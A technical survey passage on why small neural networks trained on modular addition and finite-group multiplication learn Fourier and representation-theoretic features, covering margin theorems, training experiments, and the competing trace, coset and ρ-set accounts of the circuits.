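For p = 5, the theorem requires 16 neurons and gives a maximum margin of about 0.0304. Weights of norm 1 can therefore make the correct logit exceed every other logit by at least 0.0304 on all 25 input pairs, and no weights of that norm can achieve a larger margin. Scaling the same weights to norm 10 would raise the margin to about 30.

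Every network that reaches this margin has two properties.

1. Each active neuron has a single frequency k, and its three lists are cosine waves of that frequency with equal heights. The phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves.
2. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The first property holds for every network with the largest margin, so a network that doesn't use waves cannot reach that margin. The paper also proves similar theorems for other finite groups and for a task called sparse parity.

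### One neuron, one frequency

Maximizing a margin directly is awkward because the worst example changes as the weights change. Morwani and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player chooses the weights, and an opponent chooses how often each example comes up to make the expected lead small. The opponent does best by concentrating on the worst examples, so the value of the game equals the largest margin. Finding a pair of choices that neither player can improve on proves that the weights in that pair have the largest margin.

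They guess that the opponent plays every cell equally often. The guess is reasonable because adding 1 to every a and every answer gives the same table again, so no cell is special.

A second difficulty is that the largest wrong logit depends on all the neurons jointly. The proof replaces it with the average of the wrong logits. An average never exceeds a maximum, so the correct logit's lead over the average is at least as large as its lead over the largest wrong logit. The lead over the average is also a sum of one contribution per neuron, so a single neuron can be optimized by itself.

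Multiplying out the square gives three terms for each neuron:

$$u[a]^2w[c]+v[b]^2w[c]+2\,u[a]\,v[b]\,w[c].$$

The first term contributes nothing on average. If a stays fixed while b runs through all the numbers, a + b takes each value once, so the term raises the right answer no more than the wrong ones. The second term drops out for the same reason, leaving only the product of all three lists.

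The next step writes each list as a sum of waves. Products of waves with different frequencies cancel over the whole table, and the neuron's expected lead becomes

$$\frac{p}{2(p-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}A_kB_kC_k\cos\!\big(\phi_k+\psi_k-\chi_k\big),$$

where A, B and C are the heights of the waves in u, v and w, and φ, ψ and χ are their phases. Shifting a wave sideways does not change the length of the list, so the phases are free. The best choice makes every cosine equal to 1, which requires χ = φ + ψ. This is phase alignment, derived from the table.

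The norm limits the sum of the squared heights, while the objective adds up products of three heights. If a neuron divides its allowed sum of squares evenly among n frequencies, each height falls by a factor of n^(1/2) and each product by a factor of n^(3/2). There are n such products, so the total is n^(−1/2) times what a single frequency would give.

| Frequencies in one neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 35 |
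|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead, relative to one frequency | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

An uneven split loses too. A neuron with 90% of its squared height at one frequency and 10% at another reaches 0.89.

This derivation partly answers the objection in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that writing the weights as waves assumes the link the analysis is supposed to prove. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so the Fourier transform rules out no weights in advance, and the concentration on one frequency has to be derived. The objection still applies to training, because the theorem compares finished solutions and does not describe how the weights reach them.

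### One network, every frequency

A neuron with the best expected lead cannot solve the task alone, so the proof next combines such neurons. This step depends on the choice of norm. If a neuron's weights have length ℓ, its contribution to the logits is proportional to ℓ³, and its contribution to the cubed L₂,₃ norm is ℓ³. The norm budget can therefore be split among optimal neurons in any proportion without changing the total expected lead. Morwani and colleagues say they chose the norm for this flexibility, which they need to build a network that treats all examples alike.

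Their network rests on the identity

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)^2-(\cos wa-\cos wb)^2=4\cos wa\,\cos wb,$$

where w is again the angle 2πk/p. Two squaring neurons can thus multiply a function of a by a function of b exactly, which a ReLU layer can only approximate. The score cos(w(a+b−c)) expands into four products of sines and cosines, so it takes four pairs of neurons, or eight neurons per frequency. With (p − 1)/2 frequencies, that makes 4(p − 1). Andrey Gromov had already published a family of hand-built networks earlier in 2023 that includes this one as a special case.

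The last step in proving the network optimal is to check that neither player can improve. If all frequencies have equal weight, every wrong answer gets the same logit, as in the last row of the earlier table for 5 + 4 modulo 7. The largest wrong logit then equals the average, so replacing one with the other made no difference. Every cell also has the same lead, so all examples lie on the margin and the opponent gains nothing by favoring some of them.

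The last step shows why each neuron should have one frequency while the network needs all of them. With p = 7 and a fixed total budget, the number of frequencies sharing the budget affects the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, but not its lead over the average wrong answer.

| Frequencies sharing the budget (p = 7) | Lead over the average wrong answer | Lead over the best wrong answer | Share of the largest margin |
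|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 100% |

As in the earlier example, the runners-up change from one frequency to the next, and with all three frequencies the wrong answers are level.

In their general proof, Morwani and colleagues show that every network with the largest margin must give all wrong answers to an input the same logit. The logits are therefore a constant plus a spike at c = a + b. A spike contains every frequency equally, and each neuron supplies only one frequency, so if a frequency were missing, some wrong answer would have a higher logit than the other wrong answers.

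In the squaring model of He and colleagues, the logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b, which come from the terms u[a]² and v[b]². The model's two inputs share one list of weights, so no neuron can add one wave and subtract the other. With separate lists, pairs of neurons with opposite signs cancel the squared terms, which removes the false peaks. The two results are consistent given this difference in architecture.

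### Training toward the predicted margin

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons for p = 71, more than the 280 the theorem requires. They used gradient descent for 40,000 steps and doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially once the network fits the data. They trained the squaring network with a small L₂,₃ penalty, and its normalized margin rose toward the predicted maximum of about 0.00046 for this modulus.

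The share of a neuron's spectral power at its strongest frequency measures how pure its wave is. At the start of training, this share varied from neuron to neuron. By the end, it was almost exactly 1 for nearly every neuron of the squaring network. The neurons were also spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 at each.

The theorem does not cover ReLU, but a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay behaved similarly. Its neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies, though their waves were less pure, with spectral shares clustered around 0.9. That is roughly halfway between a perfect cosine, which would score 1, and the square waves that Swaroop found, which would score about 0.81.

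*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same pattern in another two-layer network trained on the full table. Each neuron learned one frequency, its output phase was close to the sum of its input phases, and the network used all the frequencies about equally.

This result is surprising because a squaring network can also add without waves. Morwani and colleagues showed this by constructing one that memorizes the addition table. For each cell (a, b), it has two neurons whose input lists are zero except at a and b, and whose output list is zero except at the right answer. The same difference-of-squares trick makes each pair respond only to its own cell. This requires 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71, and would work equally well for a table of random answers.

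The memorizing network has a smaller margin, and the rule for splitting a neuron's budget gives an estimate of how much smaller. A list with a single nonzero entry has its power spread evenly over all the frequencies, the opposite extreme from a single wave. For p = 71 there are 35 frequencies, so the estimated margin is 35^(−1/2), or about 0.17, of the maximum. A direct calculation, with the lists scaled as favorably as possible, also gives about a sixth. The penalty on large weights therefore puts memorization at a disadvantage that grows with p.

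### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of k numbers. Their neurons have k input lists and raise the sum of the selected entries to the power k, and the norm is L₂,ₖ₊₁, which matches the new growth of the output. For k inputs, the largest normalized margin comes to

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{p-1}\cdot\frac{k!}{\sqrt{(2k+2)^{k+1}\;p^{\,k-1}}},$$

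which reduces to the earlier formula for k = 2. Each neuron again has one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and the network uses every frequency.

The case for one frequency per neuron gets stronger as the number of inputs, k, grows. Each frequency contributes a product of k + 1 heights to the expected lead, but the budget is still quadratic in the heights, so a neuron that splits its budget evenly over n frequencies gets only n^(−(k−1)/2) of the expected lead it would get from one. With four inputs, an even split between two frequencies leaves about 35%.

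For sums of k numbers modulo p, the theorem requires a width of 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons, which quadruples with each additional input. Li and colleagues say this bound may not be the tightest possible. They trained a network on sums of four numbers modulo 47 with the 2,944 neurons the theorem requires. The trained network covered all 23 frequencies almost evenly, with nearly all of each neuron's power at one frequency, and they report similar results for three and five inputs. They trained on only half of the roughly 4.9 million possible examples, although the theorem assumes all of them.

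In a one-layer transformer on the same kind of task, Li and colleagues found that each dimension of the matrix that determines attention mixed two cosine waves of different frequencies. This does not contradict their theorem, which does not cover attention, but it means the rule of one frequency per unit cannot be extended to transformers without further argument.

The steep growth in width seems to come from the activation function, not the task. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) explicitly constructs a two-layer network with sine activations that needs 2p neurons (94 for p = 47) however many numbers it adds. The network uses all the frequencies and has a high margin, but Wei and colleagues' argument does not apply to it because scaling the input of a sine does not scale its output.

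### Five frequencies or fifty-six

Morwani and colleagues proved their theorem after Nanda and colleagues had found waves in a transformer, and they present it as an explanation of that finding. They knew the shape of the weights in advance and chose the activation function and norm to make the proof work. The predicted value of the margin is better evidence than the predicted shape, because its formula has no adjustable constant. The claim that every frequency appears is the riskiest, since it doesn't match the transformer that prompted the work.

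| Network | Modulus | Share of examples used for training | Frequencies used | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, squaring (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | all | 35 | 35 |
| Two-layer, ReLU (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | all | 35 | 35 |
| Two-layer, ReLU (He and colleagues) | 23 | all | 11 | 11 |
| Two-layer, four inputs (Li and colleagues) | 47 | 50% | 23 | 23 |
| Transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 30% | 5 | 56 |

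Like transformers, recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, can learn to use few frequencies. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on addition modulo 113, and it used six: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used four.

A network does not need every frequency to answer correctly, and beyond a certain number, additional frequencies improve the margin but not the accuracy. The result in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* for wide ReLU networks with random phases holds for any prescribed set of nonzero frequencies, even a single one. Rangamani's network used six frequencies. It was still 100% accurate after he removed two, but accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four and 6.2% with five.

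A network that uses only a few frequencies has a margin closer to the maximum than its share of the frequencies would suggest. If the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found shared the budget equally in a squaring network, the margin would be about 48% of the maximum, compared with about 0.15% for a single frequency. The first few frequencies therefore provide much of the benefit, and training that ended before reaching the maximum margin could plausibly end with only a few frequencies.

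Several differences between the theorem and the transformer might explain the mismatch.

The transformer was probably wide enough, since it had 512 neurons and the theorem requires 448 for p = 113, although the theorem does not cover transformers of any size. Width does affect how closely each neuron keeps to a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues often saw weak secondary frequencies in narrower networks, and these faded as the layers got wider. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron, far fewer than the theorem requires, need not settle on a single frequency during training.

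Missing data is also an unlikely cause. The proof needs the full table because it relies on a + b taking every value equally often, but Li and colleagues trained on half the examples and still found every frequency. Rangamani raised the training share from 30% to 70%, and the number of frequencies stayed between six and eight. The tasks and architectures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

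The strength of the penalty is harder to judge. The theorem applies as the penalty approaches zero, but Nanda and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, which is large. No experiment described so far isolates the effect of penalty strength.

The best evidence suggests that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture, since McCracken and colleagues could reduce it just by adding an embedding or a layer. Their experiments establish this effect for the networks they tested, with moduli from 59 to 66, but not the reason for it, which Rangamani also leaves to future work.

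The norm may be one reason. Theorem 7 works because the network's output and its weight budget both grow with the cube of a neuron's length. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network has the same balance under ordinary weight decay, since its output and the penalty both grow with the square of its weights, so its even spread over the frequencies does not show that the norm is unimportant. A trainable embedding adds a layer of weights that multiply the others, so the output grows with the cube of the weights while the penalty still grows with the square. The same arithmetic that favors one frequency per neuron then begins to favor fewer frequencies across the network.

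For p = 113, the effect is large enough to reverse the ranking. The table below assumes the frequencies share the budget equally. The middle column divides the lead by the number of frequencies, n, as the matched norm does. The last column divides it by n^(3/2), as ordinary weight decay does when the output grows with the cube.

| Frequencies (p = 113) | Lead with unit weights | Matched norm | Ordinary weight decay, cubic output |
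|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | 2.41 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 56 (all) | 56.5 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Under the matched norm, all 56 frequencies give about twice the margin of the five frequencies. Under ordinary weight decay, the five give about 1.6 times the margin of all 56. If this is right, the transformer is maximizing a margin, but not the one in the theorem. This would also fit the finding that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, because a few frequencies beyond that number give the correct answer a good lead, and further ones mostly add to the weight penalty.

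This is a conjecture, because the calculation ignores biases, attention and skip connections, and compares only three sets of frequencies with equal weights. If it is right, a squaring network with one-hot inputs should use fewer frequencies under ordinary weight decay than under L₂,₃, with nothing else changed. Morwani and colleagues report squaring only with L₂,₃ and ordinary weight decay only with ReLU, so their experiments don't test this.

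Margin maximization alone cannot explain the learned weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules on addition modulo 31. All of them relied on a small set of frequencies, but networks trained with a rule that equalizes credit among neurons spread their reliance over more frequencies than those trained with the reference rule. The learning rule does not change which weights have the largest margin, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

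## Other finite groups and representation theory

A finite group is a finite set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing and an inverse for every element. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a finite group under addition modulo p, and the reorderings of a deck of cards form another. Every finite group has irreducible representations, which are the counterparts of the waves in modular addition, so researchers could check whether networks trained on other groups learn them too.

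Other finite groups are a harder test than another prime. For a prime modulus, renaming the numbers turns any nonzero frequency into any other, so none is simpler or more useful than the rest. In many other groups, the representations differ in dimension, and some aren't enough on their own to solve the task.

As in modular addition, the network receives two group elements a and b as one-hot vectors and has to return their product ab. Since ab and ba can differ, these networks usually have separate input weights for the left and right elements.

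### Representations and characters

A representation assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every group element g, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

$$\rho(ab)=\rho(a)\rho(b).$$

For addition modulo 7, one representation assigns to each number n the matrix that rotates the plane by n sevenths of a turn:

$$\rho(n)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wn)&-\sin(wn)\\ \sin(wn)&\cos(wn)\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\frac{2\pi}{7}.$$

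Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, as in the clock algorithm. Setting w to 2πk/7 instead gives a representation for each frequency k. Choosing a frequency therefore means choosing a representation of a cyclic group (a group generated by a single element, here 1), and the sine and cosine weights are the entries of that representation's matrices.

A representation is irreducible if no smaller subspace, such as a line, stays in place under all of its matrices. A seventh of a turn takes every line through the center to a different line, so these rotations form an irreducible representation.

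The permutations of three objects form a group called S₃, with six elements. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a symmetry of the triangle. One permutation does nothing, two rotate the triangle by a third of a turn in either direction, and three swap a pair of corners, which reflects it. Let a swap objects 1 and 2, let b swap objects 2 and 3, and let ab mean b first and then a. With corner 1 on the horizontal axis, the matrices are

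$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(a)}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(b)}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(ab)}.$$

The product is a rotation by 120 degrees, which moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Doing the swaps in the other order rotates the triangle the other way.

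These six matrices make up the standard representation of S₃. The group has two more irreducible representations, both with 1×1 matrices. The trivial one assigns 1 to every element, and the sign representation assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest. Together the three have 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 matrix entries, and any list of six weights is a combination of those entries, just as any list of p weights is a sum of waves.

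The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, meaning the sum of the diagonal entries.

| Character in S₃ | Identity | Each swap | Each rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

For modular addition, the character of n is 2cos(wn). In every representation the character reaches its maximum at the identity, and the first algorithm that researchers proposed for general groups relies on this.

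### Scoring answers by a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that a network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big).$$

If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, so no other candidate scores higher. For modular addition, the formula gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score. The scores for the two swaps above are as follows.

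| Score | Right answer | Identity and opposite rotation | Each swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sign + 2 × standard | 5 | −1 | −1 |

The sign representation can't separate the right answer from two of the wrong ones, but the standard representation alone separates it from all of them. If each representation is weighted by its dimension, all the wrong answers get the same score, as they did in modular addition when every frequency was present.

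The main experiment used S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. S₅ has six nontrivial irreducible representations: sign, two of dimension 4 (one of them called standard), two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The network used learned embeddings and a layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

Chughtai and colleagues found only the sign and standard representations in the finished network. The characters of those two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for sign and 16 (4²) for standard. Seven neurons were devoted only to sign and 119 only to standard, while 2 never became active. The researchers then edited the network, much as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition.

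| Change to the S₅ network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the relevant neuron outputs by exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Remove the standard part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |

Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.79, so the network depends heavily on the standard representation. But as in modular addition, the evidence is weakest for the middle of the computation. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard representation's neurons, and most of the rest was a function of a alone or b alone. Removing the rest didn't hurt the network's performance. It still isn't obvious how a ReLU layer would multiply two 4×4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication explicitly only for dimension one.

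They repeated the analysis on seven groups, training ReLU networks and transformers with four random seeds each. The groups included two cyclic groups and the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The same kinds of features appeared throughout, but the particular representations varied. In 50 runs on S₅ that differed only in their seed, the sign and standard representations were the most common, the other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most runs used two representations, and some used more. Transformers used fewer than the ReLU networks, despite having more weights.

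Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn low-dimensional representations more often, but the results fit this only loosely. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better at the same weight norm. They concluded that networks draw on a common family of features, but that studying one network doesn't reveal which of those features another will use.

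### The largest margin for a general group

Morwani and colleagues extended their margin theorem to groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real numbers, which include the permutations of any number of objects. The set-up is the one from modular addition: a two-layer squaring network, the L₂,₃ norm and the full table. If the group has |G| elements and d is the dimension of a representation, the largest normalized margin in their Theorem 9 is

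$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_\rho d_\rho^{2.5}},$$

where the sum leaves out the trivial representation. The theorem needs at least 2Σd³ neurons. That is 18 neurons for S₃, with a largest margin of about 0.024, and 1,190 neurons for S₅, with a largest margin of about 0.00013.

In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron's three weight lists come from a single nontrivial representation, and every nontrivial representation appears in at least one neuron. Theorem 9 is less specific than the theorem for modular addition. It leaves 16 free numbers in a list within a four-dimensional representation, and it doesn't determine how the three lists relate to each other.

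The theorem also places a condition on the group. For every element g other than the identity,

$$\sum_\rho d_\rho^{1.5}\,\chi_\rho(g)<0,$$

where χ is the character. In S₃ the sum is −1 for a swap and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for a rotation, so the condition holds. In S₅ it holds narrowly, since the sum is only −0.30 for a permutation that cycles all five objects. Among the groups of all permutations of n objects, it holds only up to S₅.

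The condition comes from the step where the proof replaces the largest wrong logit with an average of the wrong logits. With a plain average, the best neuron for a representation of dimension d would have an expected lead proportional to 1/√d, so neurons for the sign representation, which has dimension 1, would have the largest lead. Morwani and colleagues instead allow a weighted average, and putting more weight on the wrong answers that have the same sign as the right one makes the expected leads equal. In S₃, there are two such answers, which get weights of 0.27 each, and the other three wrong answers get 0.15 each. The condition ensures that none of the weights is negative.

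In a squaring network trained on S₅ with a small L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted value. Each neuron's weights were spread over several representations at the start of training and confined to just one by the end, and the larger representations had more neurons. S₃ and S₄ gave similar results.

If the condition fails, each neuron in a network with the largest margin still has a single representation, but only some of the representations appear in the network. The correct answer's score then exceeds the scores of some kinds of wrong answer by more than the margin, so those wrong answers no longer constrain the weights.

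In both Theorem 9 and the experiments of Chughtai and colleagues, each neuron uses one representation. But the theorem requires a network to use all six in S₅, while the trained ReLU networks usually used two. This is the same mismatch as the five frequencies out of 56, and the learned embedding may be part of the cause here too.

### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment, added S₆, and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices, disputing an account Nanda co-authored. They thank him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]."

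Their explanation relies on subgroups and cosets. The permutations in S₅ that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Those that move 5 to place 1 form one of its cosets, and those that move it to place 2 form another. A neuron can use such cosets to test whether the product ab moves 5 to 1. The permutation b acts first and moves 5 to some intermediate place, and a then has to move whatever is in that place to 1. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron with these input weights:

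| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for b, if b moves 5 there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight for a, if a moves that place to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If b moves 5 to 2 and a moves 2 to 1, the weights are −2 and 2, which add up to zero. If b moves 5 to 2 but a moves 4 to 1, the weights add up to −4. The sum is zero exactly when ab moves 5 to 1. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network also needs a neuron with the opposite signs. One of the two neurons is then active whenever ab does not move 5 to 1. The network can identify any permutation from 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place.

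To look for such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input weights vary within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to their total variance. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, so they could check every one. In 228 trained networks, this ratio was below 1 for some subgroup in over 99.2% of the neurons, and below 10⁻⁶ in most of them. Removing the remaining neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅.

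They also offered a reason why the logits had matched the characters so well. Suppose a network scores c by counting the objects that ab and c move to the same place. In S₃ the count is 3 for the right answer, 1 for a candidate that differs from it by a swap, and 0 for one that differs by a rotation. Subtracting 1 from each count gives 2, 0 and −1, the characters of the standard representation. Logits that match the characters are therefore equally good evidence for either algorithm.

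The dispute also concerns what is in the weights. Stander and colleagues could not find the representation matrices in the embeddings or matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation. They also point out that the trace algorithm does not explain why weights would be constant on cosets.

Their interventions are less convincing. Reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account implies. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They present this as evidence for cosets, but He and colleagues saw the same effect in modular addition with p = 23, where the only cosets are single numbers and the whole group, so the effect doesn't require nontrivial cosets.

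### What both accounts had missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and found that both descriptions of the weights were correct but incomplete.

In the triangle picture of S₃, every matrix of the standard representation moves corners to corners. It therefore permutes three particular vectors, the ones that point from the center to the corners. For S₅ the corresponding vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices permute a ρ-set. They found that a neuron's three lists have, up to scale, the form

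$$u[a]=r^{\top}\rho(a)h,\qquad v[b]=-h^{\top}\rho(b)s,\qquad w[c]=-r^{\top}\rho(c)s.$$

Here r and s are two corners, and h is a direction that all the neurons in one circuit share. The circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, or 25 neurons for the standard representation of S₅.

The neuron's input is the difference between the positions of two corners along h. The corners coincide when ab moves s to r, and the neuron is then inactive. When it is active, it lowers the logits most for candidates c that move s to r. A wrong candidate moves at least one corner to a different place than ab does, so these neurons can penalize it. The neurons that would penalize the right answer are always inactive.

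A list of this form is a combination of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It takes only one value per corner, so it is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any list with both properties must have this form. The earlier accounts mainly lacked an explanation of how the neurons fit together.

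The circuit's scores are close to the traces but not equal to them. We can calculate the difference for S₃, choosing h so that the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 along h.

| Score for c | c = ab | c differs by a swap (three cases) | c differs by a rotation (two cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| ρ-set circuit | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | −1, −1 |

The trace formula explains 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores, even though the circuit never computes a trace. The clock formula fitted the pizza network about as well. A real network can contain several circuits with different directions h, and averaging them brings the scores closer to the traces.

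ρ-sets also explain why networks prefer the standard representation of S₅ to the other four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for standard and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons in one case and 100 in the other. Across all the representations of S₅, the order in which Chughtai and colleagues had found them most often matches the size of the smallest ρ-set and not the dimension.

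### Testing an explanation by the guarantee it gives

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on a researcher's judgment of what counts as a good fit. Following earlier work by Jason Gross and others, they measured how much an explanation helps prove that a network is accurate. The proof has four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the idealized network's lead for the right answer.
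3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

A wrong explanation still gives a valid guarantee, but a weak one, because the idealized network it produces is far from the real one. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations also proves its accuracy, without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to give a good guarantee in less time. The ρ-set explanation saves time because its idealized network has the same lead on every pair, so step 2 requires checking only one pair.

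They applied the test to 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half of all the networks. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that in many of them the direction h varied between neurons, or some pairs of corners had no neuron. The networks with a varying h also had higher losses and larger weights, so they may have learned a poorer solution. The 91.7% is less impressive than it looks because Wu and colleagues left out the networks with deviations after seeing the results, but they openly claim to understand only about half of their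 networks.

A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against the coset account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and where Stander and colleagues hadn't specified a detail, such as the exact output weights, the proof had to use the worst case. The trace algorithm, which leaves the ReLU step unspecified, has no row in the table. Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

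They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results were similar. The interventions could have ruled out the coset account, but results consistent with it don't provide much support for it.

Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that each used a single representation, the property derived in Theorem 9. Theorists and interpretability researchers could therefore agree on the features, while the interpretability researchers still disagreed among themselves about the algorithm that combines them.

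### Gradient flow on any finite group

Theorem 9, like the theorem for modular addition, doesn't cover training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) follows the weights during training and proves that, from a random start, each neuron almost surely converges to a single nontrivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The result holds for every finite group, with no condition on the characters.

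The theorem does assume that the network trains on the full table, that its neurons square their input, and that the training steps are infinitely small. It also assumes that each neuron's three weight lists keep a fixed length, so only their directions change. Finally, it uses an approximation of the usual loss that is accurate while the logits are close to zero. He, Wang and colleagues prove that the two losses give similar paths over any fixed period if the output scale is small enough. But the theorem describes what happens after unlimited time, so it doesn't strictly cover the original loss.

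For a representation of dimension d, the group Fourier transform of a weight list is a d×d matrix of coefficients. The theorem shows that this matrix ends up with rank one, meaning that it is the product of a column and a row. The three matrices also line up:

$$\hat w\ \propto\ \hat v\,\hat u,$$

with a positive constant of proportionality and two similar relations for û and v̂. For modular addition the matrices are single complex numbers, and the relation reduces to phase alignment.

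If the matrix for the left input has rank one, the left input's weights have the form rᵀρ(a)h for some vectors r and h. The alignment then forces the right input to share h and the output weights to use r and the remaining vector s. These formulas match the ones Wu and colleagues found in trained ReLU networks, including the minus signs. The theory therefore explains more than the choice of one representation per neuron. It doesn't explain the ρ-set, since r and s can be any vectors, so the theorem doesn't account for the cosets in the ReLU networks.

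The proof shows that training increases a quantity Ω, which for each neuron is

$$\Omega=\sum_\rho d_\rho\,\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat w^{*}\,\hat v\,\hat u\big).$$

The weights could in principle stop at other points, such as ones with two active representations or a matrix of higher rank. He, Wang and colleagues show that this has probability zero from a random start, either because the starting weights would have to satisfy exact equalities or because a small disturbance would push the weights away from such a point.

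They tested the result on a noncommutative group with 21 elements. Each neuron settled on one representation, the second-largest singular value of its coefficient matrices shrank toward zero, and accuracy reached 100%. For groups like this one, however, the accuracy is an experimental finding, because their proof that the network as a whole ranks the right answer highest covers only a class of commutative groups.

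Marchetti, Hillar and others reached Fourier weights by another route in *Harmonics of Learning* (2024). They start from invariance, meaning that a network's output stays the same when a group transforms its input. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* summarizes their result as showing that invariance to a finite group can force the learned weights to recover that group's Fourier transform. Networks that compose group elements aren't invariant, because changing an input should change the answer, but they can have a related symmetry. In the circuits that Wu and colleagues describe, left-multiplying the input a by a group element moves each answer's logit to that answer left-multiplied by the same element.

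### Which representations a run selects

The theories make conflicting predictions for the six-dimensional representation of S₅. Theorem 9 requires it to appear in any network with the largest margin. A random starting point also favors it, because a representation of dimension d receives on average a share d²/|G| of the squared length of a random weight list, which is 30% for dimension 6 and less than 1% for sign. He, Wang and colleagues found that larger representations of S₄ ended up with more of the neurons, although smaller ones can reach a higher Ω. Yet the six-dimensional representation never appeared in the 50 runs of Chughtai and colleagues on S₅.

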